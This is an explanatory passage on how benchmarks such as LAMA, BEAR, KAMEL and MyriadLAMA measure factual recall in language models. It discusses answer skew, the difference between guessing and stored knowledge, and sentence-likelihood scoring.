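Recall also depended on which part of a fact the question asked for. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. With multiple-choice answers, questions asking for the subject were no harder than those asking for the object for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise names that they did not produce, although a multiple-choice question also lets a model rule out wrong options.

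When the strongest models wrote out reasoning steps before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but had failed to recall without them, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. If the encoding test measured only luck, we would expect reasoning to help about equally with both.

*Inside-Out* looks for unexpressed facts in a model's internal states. It measures knowledge by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one:

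$$\text{knowledge of a fact} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a simple classifier applied to its internal states. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the listed answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The classifier was trained on about 2,000 other questions from the same four relations, so it may have learned which answers are generally plausible. The researchers chose relations they considered hard to guess, but one of them was manufacturer, where names in LAMA often contain the answer. The advantage of internal scores also varied widely, from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model.

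### How far this applies to BERT

The percentages from these newer models do not apply to BERT. BERT-large has about a third as many weights as the smallest Gemma model, which failed to encode most of WikiProfile. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports a similar effect of size in the Pythia family, where recall across six relations rose from 13% at 160 million weights to 53% at 12 billion. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights named none of the book authors correctly. BERT's errors are therefore more likely than GPT-5's to reflect facts that the model never stored.

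But recall depends on the kind of fact as well as the model's size. In the same study, models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages. LAMA includes both kinds of fact, and BERT may have stored many of them even if it would fail on most of WikiProfile.

It is less clear whether BERT has the same trouble with reversed questions. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) reports that BERT did well in both directions, though it was scored on a different measure from the GPT models. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) cites earlier work in which models like BERT also had the problem.

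Their training may explain the disagreement. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that masked training lets a model answer a reversed question only if it had to predict the requested name during training. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. BERT's training masks words at random, so it will have covered both directions for some facts and only one for others. LAMA nearly always masks the object, so a correct answer may be weak evidence that BERT could name the subject.

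Researchers could use several of the methods directly on BERT, for example by placing the start of a Wikipedia passage before a LAMA question or by offering a few similar candidates. The test that uses written reasoning steps has no equivalent, because BERT does not produce them. Saynova and colleagues think their datasets could be built for models like BERT but leave this to future work, and BERT's middle layers may not have the same role as GPT-2's.

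### Which tests would justify calling a fact stored?

How much a single answer shows depends on how likely the model would be to give it without the fact. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{stored} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{not stored} \mid \text{right})} = \frac{P(\text{stored})}{P(\text{not stored})} \times \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{stored})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{not stored})}$$

Suppose there is an even chance that a model has stored a person's native language, and that it answers correctly 70% of the time when it has. When it lacks the fact, it guesses "French" 60% of the time and "Norwegian" 2% of the time. These invented numbers give the following probabilities that the fact is stored:

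| Correct answer | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| French | 54% | 43% |
| Norwegian | 97% | 23% |

For a French speaker, a right or wrong answer does little to change the original 50% chance that the model holds the fact. For a Norwegian speaker, a right answer is strong evidence that it does, but after a wrong one the chance is still nearly one in four.

Asking again in different words helps less than it seems to, because a habit of answering "French" will usually survive the new wording. Each additional test should be one that a particular shortcut would fail. Take Daniel Ceccaldi, and suppose that some model did give French as his native language. The following tests would make a strong case together:

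1. The model gives the same answer to several paraphrases, even when the other options are all plausible languages.
2. It gives different answers when the prompt has no subject or an invented Italian-sounding name. This rules out a general preference for French.
3. It gives a different answer when the prompt asks about another language connected with Ceccaldi. This rules out a simple association between his name and the word "French".
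4. A copy of the model trained without the passages that state the fact no longer gives the answer, while a copy trained without a similar number of unrelated passages still does.

The first three tests take little work, and if the model passes them, it very probably has information about Ceccaldi that it uses for this relation. Passing would not show that it stored his native language, because it might have stored that he was a French actor and inferred the language from that. Only the fourth test can distinguish storage from inference, and only if the training data still contains enough text about his nationality to support the inference.

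Showing that a fact is absent takes different evidence. The model should fail with many prompts, with a passage that leads up to the answer, and when choosing from a short list of similar options. A classifier that reads the model's internal states should do no better. Even then, the model might store the fact in a form that none of these methods can detect, so the case is much stronger if the training text never contained the fact.

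## How do later benchmarks handle skewed answers?

In WIKI-UNI, the answers within each relation are equally common, but seven relations hold over half of the facts, and some of the facts may not have been in BERT's training data. BEAR, which Wiland and colleagues published in 2024, also has equally common answers within each relation and was designed to avoid both problems.

### How BEAR is built

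Wiland and colleagues began with the 234 relations of KAMEL, a 2022 test, and removed two-thirds of them by hand. They left out relations with too few answers to balance and relations whose facts change over time, such as where a person lives. They also left out relations for which Wikidata often lists only some of the true answers, such as what an object is made of.

They then deleted subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about its manufacturer, and used GPT-4 to flag answers of the wrong kind, such as "president" in a list of named politicians. From the remaining facts, they drew a sample in which each answer within a relation is correct equally often and all relations have a similar number of facts. They favoured people, places and things with Wikipedia pages in several languages, because these are more likely to appear in other texts too.

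The result was 40,916 facts in 78 relations. The standard version of BEAR is a subset of 7,731 facts in 60 relations, limited to subjects and answers whose Wikipedia pages had at least 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. In 46 of these relations, several subjects share each answer. These relations have about 150 facts each and between 5 and 25 possible answers, so a relation with 25 answers has about six facts per answer. The other 14 relations are one-to-one, with 60 facts and 60 different answers each. (*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* gives 6.5 as the average number of options per question in the larger group, but this is the average number of facts per answer. The average number of options is about 23.)

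In BEAR, the model chooses only from the relation's list of answers. Each answer is correct equally often, so always giving the same one scores no better than choosing at random. Either strategy scores 1.7% on the one-to-one relations, 5.1% on the others and 4.7% overall.

### Scoring whole sentences

BEAR allows answers longer than one token because the model scores complete sentences instead of filling a blank. The software inserts each option into the prompt, and the sentence with the highest log-likelihood counts as the model's answer. Wiland and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Uganda. The last column shows their scores converted into probabilities that add up to 100%, assuming the scores are natural logarithms.

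| Sentence | Log-likelihood | Probability among the four |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 65% |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 26% |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 7% |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 2% |

Kampala is the only African city here, so a model could choose it knowing only that Uganda is in Africa. This kind of elimination is much less useful in BEAR's one-to-one relations, which have 60 options.

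Models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 predict each token from the text before it, so the log-likelihood of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(\text{sentence}) = \sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

BERT predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so it does not give a sentence a probability in this way. For masked models, BEAR instead uses the pseudo-log-likelihood. It hides one token at a time, records the log probability the model gives to the original token, and adds up these log probabilities.

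Hiding one piece of a word at a time would favour long words if the rest of the word stayed visible. BERT might split "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and the last piece is almost certain given the other two. So when BEAR hides a piece, it also hides the later pieces of the same word. Averaging the log probabilities instead of adding them also favours long answers, and it lowered accuracy in Wiland and colleagues' tests.

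Scoring only the answer's tokens would be faster, but accuracy was significantly lower. For masked models, one reason may be that the full score also includes the probability of the subject when the answer is visible. Suppose the subject $s$ and the answer $o$ are one token each, and ignore the scores of the prompt's own words. By Bayes' rule, the total for prompt $t$ is

$$\log P(o \mid s,t) + \log P(s \mid o,t) = \log P(o \mid t) + 2\log P(s \mid o,t) - \log P(s \mid t)$$

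The last term is the same for every option. The score therefore counts the evidence from the subject twice, but the prompt's bias toward an answer only once. Suppose again that the prompt alone gives London 40% and Bologna 1%, and that a name is 20 times as common among people born in Bologna as among people born in London. When a model fills the blank, the relative scores are 0.4 for London and 0.2 for Bologna (0.01 × 20). With the full score, they are 0.4 for London and 4 for Bologna (0.01 × 20²). BERT's probabilities need not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but whole-sentence scoring may well reduce the advantage of common answers.

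### Results on BEAR

Wiland and colleagues wrote or selected three prompts for each relation and averaged the scores over them.

| Model | All facts | One-to-one relations | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or constant guess | 4.7% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| BERT-large | 19.9% | 16.6% | 20.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 21.5% | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 26.2% | 24.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
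| Llama 2 13B | 66.9% | 66.5% | 67.0% |

BERT-large did far better on LAMA's one-to-one relations than on its other relations, but there is no such gap on BEAR. LAMA's one-to-one relations are about capitals, which BERT seems to handle unusually well, while BEAR covers a wider range. BERT-base got 63% and 65% of BEAR's "capital of" facts right with two of the prompts, but only 20% with "[country] has its governmental seat in [city]".

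BEAR still leaves room for guessing. Wiland and colleagues tested two versions of BioGPT, which has the same design as GPT-2 but learned only from biomedical titles and abstracts. The BioGPT models scored 10.8% and 13.6%, compared with 19.0% for GPT-2 medium and 26.2% for GPT-2 XL. BioGPT gained about two-fifths as many points over the 4.7% baseline as GPT-2 did. Biomedical abstracts rarely mention rock albums or football stadiums, so BioGPT probably earned many of these points from clues such as the nationality a name suggests. Some of the points may come from general facts that appear in biomedical text.

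Some of Llama 2 13B's mistakes also look like guesses. For example, it chose Turkey, with a probability of 60%, as the place where the Turkish Olympic medallist Kazım Ayvaz died. Ayvaz was born in Turkey but died in Sweden. Other mistakes, such as placing the Welsh mountain Elidir Fawr in the Massif Central in France, have no obvious explanation.

A few of the answers marked wrong on BEAR may actually be correct. In a manual check of 100 facts from the larger version of BEAR, about 11% had more than one correct answer among the options, compared with 35% for T-REx.

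### Comparing BEAR with WIKI-UNI and T-REx

BEAR and WIKI-UNI both have uniformly distributed answers, but their scores are not comparable. BERT-large scored 19.9% on BEAR and 22.6% on WIKI-UNI with typed querying, while Llama 2 7B scored 62.4% and 27.5%. BEAR has better-known subjects, different relations and shorter lists of options, and it scores whole sentences. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences affects the scores.

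The larger version of BEAR shows how much such choices can affect a score. It uses the same scoring method and evenly distributed answers, but with more answer options and less familiar subjects. BERT-large scored 10.1% on it and Llama 2 13B scored 42.0%, against a random baseline of 2.5%.

Wiland and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison of BEAR with T-REx, using the same relations, prompts and scoring for both. The models did worse on BEAR, which the researchers attribute mainly to its balanced answers and less revealing names, though they did not test the two separately. BEAR's preference for well-known subjects should make its questions easier, so it cannot explain the lower scores.

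*LM-PUB-QUIZ* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2025) presents a free software package for running BEAR, with a public leaderboard. It reports that BERT-base scored 31.3% on T-REx by filling in the blank and 40.5% by choosing among whole sentences, which is BEAR's scoring method. On the full BEAR set, the model scored 18.4%. Since BEAR's method raised the T-REx score, the lower score on BEAR must come from its facts, relations and answer lists.

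A list of options does not remove the skew in T-REx either. Ploner and colleagues continued training BERT-base on scientific abstracts, mostly from physics, and tested it at several stages. By the last stage they report, its T-REx score had fallen from 31.3% to about 1.4% when it filled the blank, but only from 40.5% to about 15.6% when it chose among sentences. Much of the fill-in-the-blank drop came from the model predicting the wrong kind of word. For Marie Curie's native language, for example, its top three words were "considered", "discussed" and "presented".

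Ploner and colleagues conclude that fill-in-the-blank tests exaggerate how much BERT forgot. They account for random guessing from the list, which would score about 4% on T-REx. But always choosing the most common answer would score about 22%, so even a score of 15.6% is weak evidence of remaining knowledge.

### Skewed predictions on balanced questions

A model can still give one answer too often on BEAR, as on WIKI-UNI. LM-PUB-QUIZ saves the model's prediction for every fact, which makes this bias easy to check. Ploner and colleagues checked for it in BEAR's continent relation, where each of six continents is the correct answer equally often. They converted each model's scores into probabilities and averaged them over all the places.

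RoBERTa-base (45% accuracy) favoured South America and Antarctica, while GPT-2 (62%) and the newer, larger Mistral 7B (98%) favoured Europe. Mistral's average was the closest to uniform, as we would expect from a model that gets nearly every answer right. But a uniform average does not prove knowledge, because a model that gave every continent the same probability for every place would also produce one.

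The researchers then replaced the places with six general subjects, such as "it" and "the region". With these subjects, Mistral's bias toward Europe appeared even stronger than GPT-2's. Mistral evidently had enough information about the real places to outweigh this bias.

Models can also favor well-known options in multiple-choice tests. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 31.2% of four-option questions correctly when the researchers chose the wrong options at random, and 31.1% when all three wrong options were better known than the right one. But in the second case, it chose one of the two best-known options 66% of the time, compared with the 46% expected if it had spread its mistakes evenly across the three wrong options.

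Famous wrong options also lowered the scores of stronger models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. BEAR balances how often each option is correct, but not how famous the options are.

### KAMEL and MyriadLAMA

KAMEL and MyriadLAMA address other weaknesses of LAMA and leave the answers skewed.

| | BEAR | KAMEL | MyriadLAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 60 | 234 | 41 |
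| Test questions | 7,731 | 46,800 | 24,643 |
| Answers equally common | Yes | No | No |
| Answers of several tokens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts per relation | 3 | 1 | 100 |

Kalo and Fichtel designed KAMEL for models that generate text. It accepts alternative names, such as "USA" for the United States, and includes questions with up to ten correct answers. Each prompt can include up to ten solved examples from the same relation as the question. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it gives.

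Kalo and Fichtel sampled the facts at random, so the skew in Wikidata carried over to their benchmark. The best model, OPT-13B, scored 93.0% on animal breeds because most of the animals are racehorses, for which the answer is "Thoroughbred". It scored 91.6% on continents, where Antarctica is also a very common answer. Always giving the most frequent answer from the training facts scored 9.7% overall, more than half of OPT-13B's 17.6%.

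The solved examples may make the problem worse. They show the model what an answer should look like, but when most of a relation's facts have the same answer, they also show it that answer. OPT-13B's score rose from 10.9% with one example to 17.6% with ten, and part of this gain may come from learning the common answers. Cao and colleagues avoided this in their LAMA experiment by choosing examples whose answers differed from the correct one.

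MyriadLAMA, from *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, mainly varies how questions are worded. It takes its questions from LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA that leaves out subjects whose names most reveal the answer. The researchers wrote five prompts for each relation, used GPT-4 to paraphrase them and added alternative names for the subjects. MyriadLAMA also accepts more correct answers than LAMA does, but the main answers are still single tokens.

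BERT-large scored 24.5% with LAMA-UHN's original prompts but averaged only 11.0% across MyriadLAMA's prompts. It scored 44.5% with the best prompt for each relation, and it got 65.6% of the facts right with at least one prompt. The 65.6% probably includes many lucky guesses, since BERT-large gave the same answer to two prompts for the same fact only 17% of the time.

Using many prompts reduces the influence of any one wording, but it does not change how common each answer is. The constant guess that scored 23.8% on LAMA-UHN would probably score about the same on MyriadLAMA, which would be more than twice BERT-large's average.

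Solved examples also raise scores substantially on MyriadLAMA. Llama 3 8B scored 34.3% without examples, 52.1% with four from any relation and 68.7% with four from the same relation. The paper interprets such gains as evidence that models store more than they can usually recall. But as with KAMEL, the examples may also show the model which answers are common.

### Newer models on BEAR

Researchers still use BEAR. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses it to relate a model's answers to how often each fact appears in its training text. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses it to study which training texts influence a model's answers. That study considers only facts that the model "had a fair chance to learn", a condition that WIKI-UNI does not guarantee.

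*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* tested newer models with five prompts per relation instead of three. ModernBERT-large, a recent masked model, scored 22.0%, slightly above RoBERTa-large's 21.1%. Among the generative models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2%, Gemma 3 12B 53.9% and Qwen3.5 9B 51.0%, all below Llama 2 13B's 66.9% in the original study. The extra prompts are unlikely to explain this, because scores for models tested in both studies differ by only about a point.

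These newer generative models had extra training to follow instructions, which can make facts harder to recall. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B with and without this training by giving it unfinished sentences to complete with the areas of 100 places. It got 72% right without the training and 32% with it. A lower BEAR score may therefore reflect the extra training rather than a lack of facts in the original training text.

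Ranking sentences may also miss abilities that a model shows when it answers a question directly. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models on ten multiple-choice datasets using two methods. One asked the question and showed the options. The other turned each option into a statement and checked which one the model assigned the highest likelihood. As model size increased, accuracy rose steeply with direct questions but slowly with statements, where it levelled off.

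In Wiland and colleagues' study, BEAR scores rise clearly with model size, from 16.4% for the smallest OPT model to 47.9% for the largest. The difference from Bondielli and colleagues' results may come from the questions or from the scoring, since they average token scores and BEAR adds them up. A BEAR score does not show how often a model would answer the same questions correctly in a conversation.

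### Open-ended questions

If nearly every question has a different answer, repeating one answer barely raises a model's score. The model can still guess an answer of the right type. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models on their recall of scholarly references and describes the lowest level of performance as "templated fabrication", evidently meaning that the models produced references with the right form but invented content. Such guesses rarely match a real reference, so they barely raise the score either.

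Open-ended questions can hide partial information, however. The small models in Fouilhé and colleagues' study could name almost no book authors, but they scored at least 50% in every category when they chose between the right answer and one random alternative. Guessing would average 50%, so a score near 50% shows little, but a score well above it means the model has some useful information.

Open-ended tests can also have a common answer. The 2026 LM-KBC challenge covers six relations and requires every correct answer to each question, but there may be none. A living person, for example, has no city of death. Khalil and Mourad explain that when no answer exists, a model gets full marks for giving none and zero for naming anything.

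In three of the relations, 18–42% of the training questions have no answer. Always answering "none" would score about 40% on city of death, where Khalil and Mourad's best system scored 57.0%. It would score nearly 20% over the whole test, compared with 29.6% for the organisers' baseline, which always gives an answer. Skewed answers are a much smaller problem for the two relations with numerical answers, such as the area of a lake. Each of their questions has an answer, the model must come within 5% of it, and the values vary too widely for any one number to be right often. The best system scored 82.0% on area but only 31.6% on seating capacity.
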